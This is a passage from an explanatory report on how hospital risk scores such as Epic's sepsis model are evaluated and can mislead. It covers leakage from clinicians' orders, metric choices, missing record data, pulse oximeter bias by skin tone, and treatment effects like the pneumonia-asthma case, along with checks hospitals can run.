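In the later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested for this directly using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each patient they found the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers then evaluated version 1 at three cut-off times, using the highest score each patient had reached by that time.

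| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 has no clinical meaning, since it includes scores that the model calculated after patients already had sepsis. The 0.62 closely matches the earlier Michigan result. Before any sign of treatment, the model did no better than chance. Its PPV was 5%, about what a hospital would get by choosing patients at random, because about 5% had sepsis.

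The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 could reflect sparser data as well as leakage, because any model has less information earlier in a stay. At the first sign of treatment, the records of septic patients contained a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but excluded all orders from the current stay. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. On these figures, most of the drop in Epic's model came from the difficulty of predicting sepsis early, and the doctors' orders plausibly account for the rest. A second analysis, which grouped patients by number of orders, also found that Epic's model did worse before treatment at every level of available data.

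The cut-off may also be too strict, because doctors order lactate tests and antibiotics for reasons other than sepsis. A quarter of the antibiotic orders for septic patients came more than 11 hours before they met the criteria, and some of those orders may have been unrelated to the sepsis that followed. In those cases, excluding every score after the cut-off would discard some warnings that could have helped. But the usual test, which includes all scores up to the onset, overstates the model's performance, and a hospital needs to know how much the two results differ.

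Studies elsewhere found the same poor timing. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 encounters that began in two county emergency departments in Houston. When an alert at any time during the stay counted, version 1 of the model caught 41.5% of sepsis cases, with a PPV of 31.4%. When sepsis had to follow the alert within six hours, it caught 14.7%, with a PPV of 7.6%. Among septic patients with an alert, the median lead time from alert to onset was zero minutes, and half the alerts came after sepsis had begun.

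*Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) compared the Epic model with three simple bedside scores in 60,507 admissions. At a threshold of 8, the Epic model had better balanced accuracy than all three but took longer than two of them to turn positive. At its higher thresholds, clinicians had shown that they suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold, according to EHRIntelligence. These studies measured late and misdirected alerts, but none counted the patients harmed by such alerts.

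### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds together the outputs of many small decision trees instead of weighting each fact once, and its target is sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3. In a statement in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, corporate documents showed that Epic was also reducing the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before use.

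In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (February 2026) reports these figures, which came from Epic. The study tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had first adjusted the model to their own past patients.

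| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC per prediction, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per encounter at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis encounters excluded by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Median lead time before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

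The study calculated both versions' scores for the same encounters, which allows a fair comparison. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%, and version 2 performed better at every site and threshold.

Version 2 also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers moved the cut-off earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Its AUROC was then 0.80 to 0.90, a loss of 0.01 to 0.03, and the median lead time before that order was 1.4 to 7.1 hours. This is much better than version 1's result in the Kamran study. However, the alerts were live during the study, so an alert that led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics could have helped create the case of sepsis it had predicted. The researchers checked for this and found that sepsis was no more common after the switch to version 2 than before, although all four systems had already been using alerts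 from version 1.

The threshold row shows that to catch 60% of cases, Michigan needs a threshold of 14 and Emory needs one of 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would catch fewer than 60%, because the score is not a probability and the same number means different things at different sites.

Epic recommends that hospitals ignore scores from the first hour if the patient does not yet have a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, because those scores are unreliable. The study therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan they made up 30.1% of sepsis cases. The model's 60% sensitivity there applies only to the remaining cases, so it flagged only about 42% of all sepsis cases. At the other three sites it flagged between 48% and 54%. Doctors had probably recognised many of the excluded patients already, since meeting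 the criteria so early generally means that someone ordered a culture and antibiotics soon after arrival. Excluding them is therefore reasonable in a test of whether the model adds anything, but hospitals should know which patients the 60% figure covers.

Lead times need similar care. They are medians among the patients the model correctly flagged, with each patient's lead time counted from when the score first crossed the threshold. At MetroHealth, a quarter of these alerts came less than an hour before onset and another quarter more than 27 hours before. An alert on Monday for sepsis that starts on Wednesday may reflect an early sign of infection or just a frail patient whose score was always high, and the median lead time doesn't separate the two cases.

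### One model under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham between March and August 2024, while the system was calculating scores without showing them to clinicians. They had trained it locally using the Sepsis-3 definition. Its AUROC was 0.94 for SEP-1, 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the Adult Sepsis Event.

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, even though it was not trained on that definition. Timing may be part of the reason. SEP-1 sets the onset latest, at a median of 5.8 hours after arrival, while the Adult Sepsis Event sets it earliest, at 1.7 hours. The later onset gave the model more time and more data. SEP-1 also requires inflammation and organ dysfunction, which show up in the vital signs and blood tests that the model uses.

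The definition that makes a score look best also depends on the metric. At thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity, the PPV was 11.4% for Sepsis-3, 6.8% for SEP-1 and 5.9% for the Adult Sepsis Event. A vendor could therefore quote SEP-1 for the best AUROC or Sepsis-3 for the smallest share of false alarms. The median lead time was 3.4 hours for Sepsis-3, 4.5 for SEP-1 and 1.4 for the Adult Sepsis Event.

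The researchers then ran the kind of test that Kamran and colleagues had introduced. They concluded that performance did not drop significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, but this conclusion is too generous given their own results. For Sepsis-3, excluding scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order changed nothing, because the Sepsis-3 onset in this study was the time of the first culture or antibiotics, and the main analysis had already excluded nearly all of those scores. Only the lactate order could come well before the onset. When the researchers kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

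Even so, the drop to 0.75 is hard to interpret. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the PPV across all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same analysis, and giving the model less information should not by itself raise it. More likely, the restriction also changed which patients were compared, leaving a group in which sepsis was more common and harder to tell apart from other illness. At the four health systems in the February study, the cut-off at the first lactate order caused a drop of at most 0.02. Version 2 therefore appears to depend much less on doctors' orders than version 1 did, but the result at Mass General Brigham is a good reason for each hospital to check lactate separately.

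Studies that use the Sepsis-3 definition may also define onset differently. The February study used the first moment a patient met all the criteria, while Ostermayer and colleagues used the moment organ function worsened. A difference of a few hours matters a great deal when the median lead time is two to ten hours.

The choice of patients also affects the AUROC. At Mass General Brigham, 68.1% of encounters were emergency department visits after which the patient went home. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and many were probably easy to recognise as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 across all encounters. The two Michigan studies of version 1 covered only hospitalised patients, so part of the apparent improvement from 0.63 to 0.89 comes from including easier patients.

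### One score per stay or one per prediction

Version 2 calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for three days has nearly 300 scores. Most studies keep only each patient's highest score before sepsis onset or discharge, then test whether these maximums were higher in patients with sepsis than in those without it. The alternative is to treat every score as a separate prediction and check whether sepsis followed within a fixed period.

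Take three invented patients on a ward where the model produces a score every four hours and raises an alert at 30.

| Hours since admission | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 35 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Sepsis at hour 22 |
| Patient B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | Home at hour 24 |
| Patient C | 5 | 5 | – | – | – | – | Home at hour 6 |

Evaluated per stay, the model has an AUROC of 1, because the highest score is 35 for the patient with sepsis and 25 and 5 for the other two. The only alert is correct and comes 22 hours before onset.

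Suppose instead that each score has to predict sepsis within the next four hours. Only one of the 14 scores should then be high, patient A's 20 at hour 20. It is higher than 6 of the other 13 scores, so the AUROC is 6/13, or 0.46. The alert at hour 0 is a false alarm because sepsis had not occurred by hour 4, and the model raised no alert when sepsis was close, so its sensitivity and PPV are both zero.

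The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with real patients. They tested version 2, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. Per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about 6 false alerts for each true one. Per prediction, with an eight-hour horizon, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

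Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method is biased as well as different. For a patient with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which ignored any false alarms earlier in the stay. For a patient without sepsis, they took the highest score of the whole stay. Clinicians could not apply this rule, because they don't know at the time which eight hours will precede onset. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

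This second effect can also lower a model's measured performance. In the Kamran study, which excluded people who only visited the emergency department, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours. The patients without sepsis had far more chances to reach a high score, which probably lowered the reported AUROC, which was 0.62. Using a single score per stay can therefore overstate or understate a model's performance, depending on how long each group was observed.

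The per-prediction figures also depend on the prediction horizon. An alert nine hours before onset counts as false under an eight-hour horizon, even if it would have helped. In the February study, the PPV per prediction at Michigan was 2% over four hours, 3% over twelve hours and 13% over the whole stay. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. This method doesn't reward the model for giving higher scores early in a stay, when sepsis usually appears, which may partly explain why their AUROC of 0.62 is well below the 0.75 to 0.86 at the other four systems. The lack of local training may be another reason.

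The better measure depends on how staff act on the score. If a high score puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, counting one result per stay is close to what staff experience. If each alert sends a nurse to the bedside, the hospital needs to know how often that visit finds a patient who is about to develop sepsis. A third method, which *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* calls fixed horizon evaluation, grades the model at a set number of hours before onset. It is useful for comparing models, but no ward can use a model that way because staff do not know in advance when onset will occur.

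### What version 2 repaired

Epic replaced the billing codes with a clinical definition, made local training part of the set-up and, according to STAT, gave antibiotic orders less influence. The new version performed better than version 1 on the same patients, including on predictions made before clinicians had acted. The revision was a substantial success in repairing a faulty target, and outside criticism of version 1 probably helped prompt it.

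Sepsis-3 leaves part of the original problem in place, because sepsis that nobody treated is missing from both the training data and the studies that evaluate the model. Version 2 also still uses laboratory results and medication records, both of which can reveal a doctor's suspicion. Its target is still hours later than when the surveyed clinicians would have started treatment. Most alerts are still false, with a PPV at Mass General Brigham that did not exceed 50% at any threshold. Dutta and colleagues also found relatively poor calibration. None of these studies was designed to test whether the alerts save lives.

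### Testing the definition and the clock

A hospital can check its own data for these faults if it has stored every score with its time, and the times of the relevant orders. Before anyone looks at the results, the hospital should write down how it defines the outcome, which event marks the onset, the prediction horizon and which patients to include. Otherwise it can too easily choose whichever combination gives the best figure.

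The tester then finds the first culture, lactate and antibiotic order for each patient, discards the scores that came later, and recalculates the AUROC, sensitivity and PPV. Doing this separately for each type of order is useful because the AUROC for Sepsis-3 at Mass General Brigham fell only when the cut-off was the first lactate order. The tester should confirm that the chosen onset is not itself one of these orders, and should apply the same cut-off to patients without sepsis. The tester can then compare the results with those of a simple model built from vital signs and age, with no access to orders. If performance falls by the same amount in both models, early prediction is probably just hard, but if it falls much more in the vendor's model, that model has probably been relying on doctors' orders.

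Moving the onset several hours earlier is another easy check. If most alerts come after the hospital's clinicians would have wanted to treat, a good AUROC is of little use to them.

None of these calculations can find sepsis that no doctor suspected, because it was never recorded as sepsis. Someone has to read charts to find those cases. A good place to start would be a sample of patients who deteriorated or died without ever receiving antibiotics, and a sample of patients whom the model flagged but nobody treated, since some of these apparent false alarms may turn out to be correct.

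## Checking what the patient record leaves out

A hospital record lists the tests staff ordered, the diagnoses they entered and the drugs they gave, so an illness such as sepsis is missing until someone looks for it. These records can be sparse. *Evidence-Conditioned Completion and Synthesis of Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that the median visit in MIMIC-IV, a research collection of hospital visits, had values for 7.8% of the clinical measurements in the study. At Duke Health in North Carolina, the figure was 25%.

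Most blanks in a patient record are harmless, because nobody needs every test. But a risk score has to give each patient a number, so its designers must decide what a blank means. It can mean that the patient is healthy or that nobody has examined them.

### Survival and the hour of a blood test

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well the results of laboratory tests and the circumstances in which doctors ordered them each predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals.

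Their main example is the white blood cell count, which can be abnormal in infections, leukaemia and other diseases. Of patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 pm. The hour of the test does not affect anyone's health. But doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test ordered at 4 am reflects a doctor's worry about the patient, which is not recorded in the result. Similarly, 78.9% of patients survived when a normal count came within a day of their previous test, but over 95% survived when an abnormal count came at least a year after the previous test.

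For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a patient had the test was associated with survival. In 211 of these, tested patients were more likely to die, as one would expect if doctors test people they are worried about. In the other 22, tested patients were more likely to survive. These included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors typically order at routine check-ups. A missing blood gas test therefore suggests that the patient was well enough not to need one, while a missing cholesterol test may suggest that the patient never comes for check-ups.

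In the study's best-known result, timing predicted survival better than the test result did for 118 of 174 tests. The models behind that figure used two consecutive tests, so "timing" included the interval between them. With only one test per patient, the result was the best single predictor for 51% of tests, and the hour or day was best for 48%. Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, adding only age, sex and race. A model that included the patient's diseases and drugs would probably gain less from timing.

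Statisticians call missingness informative when the absence or timing of an entry carries information. Agniel and colleagues argue that developers should use this information rather than treat it as noise, and it does make predictions more accurate. But it depends on the habits of particular staff, and the researchers acknowledge that a model built on it might work only at the two hospitals they studied. This information also helps least with patients whom no doctor is concerned about, as was true of the sepsis alerts that followed antibiotic orders.

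### Patients with thin records

A blank can also mean that the patient could not get to a doctor. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, studied 134,513 participants in All of Us, a US research programme that links health records to surveys. For 29 of 37 conditions, participants who had delayed care or had trouble affording it were more likely than the rest to report an illness missing from their record. Among participants who said they had high blood pressure, for example, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of this group and 41% of the rest. The average gap across conditions was modest, with 2.0 missing diagnoses per person against 1.7. Patients may have reported some of these illnesses by mistake, and other diagnoses may be in the records of hospitals outside the programme, a problem that *Investigation into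 EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* examines.

The researchers then trained a model to predict who would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within two years. Its AUROC was 0.754, with no significant difference between the groups. But at the threshold the researchers chose, it flagged 66.4% of new cases among people with standard care, 58.2% among those with cost problems and 57.0% among those who had delayed care. A hospital that compared only the AUROCs would have missed these differences.

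These percentages are less certain than the paper suggests. It gives each one a margin of error of less than a point, but only about 310 of the 52,046 people (0.6%) developed diabetes. In a group with 100 cases, chance alone could move the sensitivity by nearly 10 points in either direction. People with poor access were also younger, which by itself would tend to lower their predicted risk. However, the study counted only diabetes diagnosed in the record, so it missed undiagnosed cases, and the true gap may be wider. When Zink and colleagues gave the model participants' self-reported conditions, sensitivity in the group with cost problems rose from 58.2% to 69.4%, which suggests that gaps in the record caused at least part of the shortfall.

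Some people with thin records see doctors often, but in another network. *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model* compared a Florida network's records with insurance claims. Its measure of how completely the records covered each patient's care averaged 20%, and 91.9% of patients scored below 50%.

Uneven records can also make a model look better in testing than it is. *Misleading Results in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Predictive Models* found that models predicted recorded diagnoses better than diagnoses from a structured interview. In people with a recorded diagnosis, 65% of the variables were zero, compared with 89% in people without one. The difference was smaller when people were grouped by interview diagnosis (69% against 86%). The models may have succeeded partly by identifying people with fuller records, who also had more chances to be diagnosed.

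### Two equally ill patients

Suppose a hospital offers a nurse's support to patients who score 8 or more on a simple points system. Ana and Bea are both 67, and both have high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney disease and an HbA1c of 9.5%, which means their blood sugar is poorly controlled. Ana sees a doctor in the hospital's network six times a year. Bea goes to a free clinic that keeps its own records. Her only visit to the hospital was for a sprained wrist, when a nurse took her blood pressure.

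| Item | Points | Ana's record | Bea's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| High blood pressure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 3 | 3 | 0 (no entry) |
| Kidney disease diagnosis | 3 | 3 | 0 (no entry) |
| HbA1c above 9% | 2 | 2 | 0 (no test) |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 3 |

Ana gets the nurse and Bea does not. The software can detect only one of the three gaps in Bea's record, the missing HbA1c result. A diabetes diagnosis that nobody entered looks the same as not having diabetes. If Bea later needs emergency care at another hospital, this hospital's evaluation will count her low score as a correct prediction.

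Bea's record makes her look healthier than she is. The same is true of patients on whom the health system spent less than on other, equally sick patients, but replacing cost with a count of diagnoses would not help Bea.

### An instrument that errs by skin tone

Sometimes a field in the patient record is filled in, but the value is wrong for some groups of patients. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood from how the tissue absorbs light. It tends to read too high in people with darker skin. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five devices that the English health service had supplied for home use. They compared the readings with arterial blood samples in 903 intensive care patients, and measured skin tone with an optical instrument instead of using ethnicity. On average, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage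 points higher for patients with darker skin than for patients with lighter skin.

An error of that size matters when a decision depends on a threshold. When the true saturation was 92% or less, the devices showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on darker skin, depending on the device, and in 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin. Hospital monitors may do better than cheap home devices, but they also have this problem. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that dangerously low oxygen despite a reassuring reading was more common in Black than in White patients on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* found low oxygen that the oximeter had missed in 18.3% of Black, 20.9% of Hispanic and 13.0% of White patients with COVID-19. That study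 could include only patients who had a blood sample soon before or after a reading, so the rates may not apply to everyone on a ward.

*Impact of ethnicity on the accuracy of measurements of oxygen saturations* notes that many severity scores use the oxygen reading. Suppose a deterioration score gives two points for a saturation of 92–93%, one point for 94–95% and none above that. A patient whose true saturation is 93% loses one point if the oximeter shows 94%, and both points if it shows 96%. This patient must be sicker in some other way, such as breathing faster, to trigger the same alarm as a patient with an accurate reading.

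*Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups* describes a pattern like this in 748 patients with COVID-19 whom a large teaching hospital moved to intensive care. At transfer, oximeter readings were similar across ethnic groups, but median saturation in arterial samples was 94.4% in White patients, 93.0% in Black and mixed-ethnicity patients and 91.6% in Indian and Pakistani patients. The last two groups were also breathing faster. Falsely high readings could have produced these differences by delaying transfer, but so could other causes of delay. In a study of 87,971 patients, *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* found that hidden low oxygen was associated with organ dysfunction and death. Researchers have measured the error and its association with worse outcomes, but how much of the harm occurs through a risk score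 has to be inferred.

*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) shows that subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings would not be enough. The errors vary more in Black patients as well as being higher on average, and subtraction changes only the average. A correction large enough to catch as many true cases as in white patients would cause more false alarms. The error can also affect other inputs. Staff give extra oxygen partly because of the reading, so a rule that requires a patient to be on oxygen may also work against non-white patients, as *A requirement for the use of supplementary oxygen* argues.

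### A dog's prescription and a missing workplace

An accurate entry can still mislead if the software lacks information about what the entry refers to. NarxCare, sold by Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health), scores patients using state registries of prescriptions for controlled drugs such as opioids. Clinicians act on these scores. In an account published by LAist, a woman awaiting a scan before a hip replacement in Indiana in 2022 recalled a nurse practitioner telling her that her score was too high for him to give her any narcotics.

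*Can Not Compute*, a column in the Torrington Telegram, a local Wyoming newspaper, claimed that the score also drew on pet prescriptions. A newspaper column is weak evidence, but there is a plausible mechanism. Minnesota's prescription registry lists an animal's drugs under its owner. According to a guide from Appriss Health (2019), the score gives heavy weight to overlapping prescriptions of the same type of drug from two prescribers. If the software did not separate the animal's prescriptions from the owner's, a vet and the owner's doctor could be counted as two prescribers for the same patient.

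According to Minnesota PMP's *Reporting Veterinary Prescriptions Frequently Asked Questions*, NarxCare leaves animal prescriptions out of its scores, and whoever dispenses the drug must mark it as veterinary. The safeguard presumably depends on someone at a pharmacy or clinic filling in that field correctly, and the guidance covers only one state. The vendor, Bamboo Health, says in its *NarxCare Fact Sheet* (2023) that its overdose risk score should not be the sole reason for giving or refusing medication, and that clinicians can review the prescriptions themselves in the report. A clinician who did so might well notice that the prescriber was a vet, which the score alone could not show. The claim about pets belongs among the alleged harms. The broader dispute over the score's validity also remains open, because the US Food and Drug Administration rejected a 2023 petition against NarxCare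 on procedural grounds, Pain News Network reports.

Stanford's hospital system made a simpler mistake in December 2020, when it used a rule written by people to decide which employees would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. The ranking took into account infection risk, age and the unit where someone worked, according to a chief resident's email quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2020). Resident doctors, who are still in training and rotate between departments, had no assigned unit. Residents told Palo Alto Online that they received zero points for location as a result, and fewer points for age because they were young.

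Route Fifty reports that only seven of about 1,300 residents made the list, in the same week that Stanford asked residents to volunteer for intensive care. The chief medical officer apologised, and Stanford quickly revised the plan to give residents priority. The explanation comes from the residents' side, but the misallocation is not in doubt. Location was a reasonable proxy for exposure to the virus among people with a fixed workplace, but for everyone else the rule treated a blank location as no exposure.

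### What to do about a blank

A developer can fill in a missing value, mark it as missing in the model's input, decline to give a score, or collect the information, and each option would affect Bea differently.

Imputation fills in a missing value with an estimate. The simplest method uses a typical value from patients who had the test. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) lacked HbA1c results for 57% of its 707 patients. The median among the rest was 5.7%, about the threshold for prediabetes. That value is probably too high for most untested patients, whose doctors saw no reason to test them, and far too low for Bea, whose score would stay at 3. Better methods estimate the value from the patient's other data, but they generally assume that tested and untested patients with similar records are similarly healthy. Bea's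 record looks like a healthy woman's, so these methods would give her a healthy woman's HbA1c. Imputation also won't fill in her missing diagnoses unless the developer treats them as unknown.

The second option is a missingness indicator, an extra input that is 1 when a value is missing and 0 otherwise. Its weight in the model reflects how past patients with that blank fared. If most untested patients were healthy, the indicator will lower Bea's score further. The indicator also makes the model depend on current testing practice. Suppose doctors order a lactate test for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 20 of the tested patients and 18 of the other 900 deteriorate. A model with only the indicator predicts a risk of 20% for tested patients and 2% for the rest. If the hospital starts testing everyone on admission, the model will predict 200 deteriorations, though the patients are no sicker and about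 38 will deteriorate as before. An indicator for poor access doesn't help much either. Zink and colleagues added one for standard care and found no difference in AUROC and only a small gain in sensitivity for people who had delayed care.

The software can also abstain, showing "not enough data" instead of a number. This avoids false reassurance, and Epic's advice to ignore some sepsis scores from the first hour applies the same idea. But abstaining can leave patients with thin records without help. If the nurse's programme takes only patients with scores, Bea is no better off than she was with a 3, so someone has to assess the patients without scores by other means. The software also needs a rule for when to abstain. Bea's absent diagnoses would not show up as blank test results, so a rule based on her number of visits would work better than one based on blank results.

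Collecting the information is the only option that could give Bea the right score. If someone asked her which illnesses she has, her score would rise by six points to 9, even before a blood test. Asking takes staff time and reaches only people the hospital can contact, and Zink and colleagues note that most clinics do not have patients' own reports in a usable form. Full collection is rarely realistic for unusual tests, which were missing for more than 95% of patients in *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025). A hospital can save effort by working out the lowest and highest score each patient could have, then questioning only those whose answers could change the decision. That includes Bea, whose true score lies between 3 and 11, but not a patient who could reach at most 6.

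*Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study that predicted bloodstream infections at a Belgian hospital, warns that the most suitable method may differ between hospitals and must still work once the model is in use. For instance, a method that fills gaps with a patient's later results can't be used on a live ward.

### Tracing, comparing and blanking out

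In the first check, which needs no statistics, the hospital writes down who records each input, when they record it, and what a blank or wrong value might mean.

| Input | Who records it, and when | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c | The laboratory, after a clinician orders it | Blank because nobody saw a need, or because the patient saw nobody |
| Diabetes diagnosis | A clinician, some time after the disease began | Absent because the patient goes elsewhere |
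| Oxygen saturation | A nurse or a monitor, at each check | Too high in darker skin |
| Controlled-drug prescription | Whoever dispenses the drug | The patient is an animal |
| Place of work | The employer | Blank for staff who rotate |

People who enter the data should help fill in this list, because they know which fields they skip on a busy shift. The hospital should also run a few invented cases through the score. At Stanford, one invented resident with no assigned unit would have exposed the problem.

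The second check compares performance by record density. The tester groups patients by their number of visits in the previous year, then calculates each group's calibration and its sensitivity and PPV at the real threshold. Zink and colleagues' results show why AUROC is not enough. *The EHR Density Index* (Bhatia, Lash and colleagues, 2026) offers a more refined measure of density, which accounts for how often patients use care and is largely distinct from how ill they are. The amount of data will not explain every difference between groups, though. Sim, Cho and colleagues (2025) reached the conclusion in their title, *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity*, after testing an early warning score made by the company that employs some of them. Comparing patients on the same kind of ward would help to separate the effects of clinical context and data quantity.

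This check fails if the developers already removed patients with thin records. *Translational Gaps in Graph Transformers for Longitudinal EHR Prediction* (2026) criticises one model for excluding anyone with fewer than two visits, which can inflate performance. The patients who remain are also sicker. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014), a study of 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia, found that severely ill patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy ones. The outcome used in the check must not depend on access to care either. Deaths from a national register, or emergency admissions from insurance claims, are better than diagnoses that only this hospital could have made.

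For the third check, the tester takes patients with full records, blanks out some fields and calculates the score again. Deleting one field at a time may reveal little. Ana would still score 9 without her HbA1c and 8 without her diabetes diagnosis, so she would keep her place. But fields tend to go missing together, because one visit produces several of them. If the tester deletes all but one of Ana's visits, her score could fall to 3, like Bea's. The tester can check the effect of faulty instruments in the same way, by raising every oxygen reading by 1.5 points and counting how many alarms disappear.

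A blank often means that the patient is at lower risk, so a large drop does not prove that the score is wrong. The tester has to compare the score's predictions with what happened to real patients who have those blanks. If the score gives them an average risk of 5% and 12% of them need emergency admission, the hospital should not use the score to turn such patients away.

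## Accounting for the treatment behind the data

Patient records show how people fared with the treatment they received, so even complete and accurate records can misrepresent how dangerous a condition is. When good care keeps a dangerous condition from killing people, the condition looks safe in the data. A score built on that data may then steer patients away from that care.

### Why asthma seemed to protect against pneumonia

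*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and safer for people who do not need a hospital bed.

The most accurate models were neural networks, which are hard to interpret. On one of the project's datasets, they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. According to one of these rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

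The rule was correct about past patients. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. At home they would have been in much more danger than other patients, but a score used for admissions would have counted asthma as a reason to send them home. Even a perfect forecast of the recorded deaths would have led to this mistake, so the fault was in the specification.

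The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients or removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who may also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing a single weight. They found the problem before any clinician acted on the scores, so it did not harm patients.

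Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to another of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died. They used a newer kind of readable model, which fits a separate risk curve for each of 46 facts about the patient and adds up the results, along with a few terms for pairs of facts. On 4,352 patients held back for testing, its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to read. The differences are small, but using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on this dataset.

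The new model found the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too received earlier and more aggressive care. AAAS's talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s neural network had learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed, because the rule-based system had no rules about either. Reading the rule-based system was therefore an incomplete check on the neural network, and the team had been right to worry about patterns it could not see.

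### What a repair has to guess

An expert can repair the readable model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it gives an asthmatic patient the same score as an otherwise identical patient without asthma, which is still too low if asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous. Redrawing it requires an estimate of that added danger, and the records are a poor source because so few asthmatic patients went without intensive treatment.

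People with asthma also tend to seek care sooner, which Caruana (2017) gives in *Transparent ML* as another reason for the pattern. This complicates the repair because the correct weight depends on how much each cause contributes. A new admission policy would remove the benefit of intensive care, but people with asthma would presumably still come in early, and patients who come in early may really be at lower risk.

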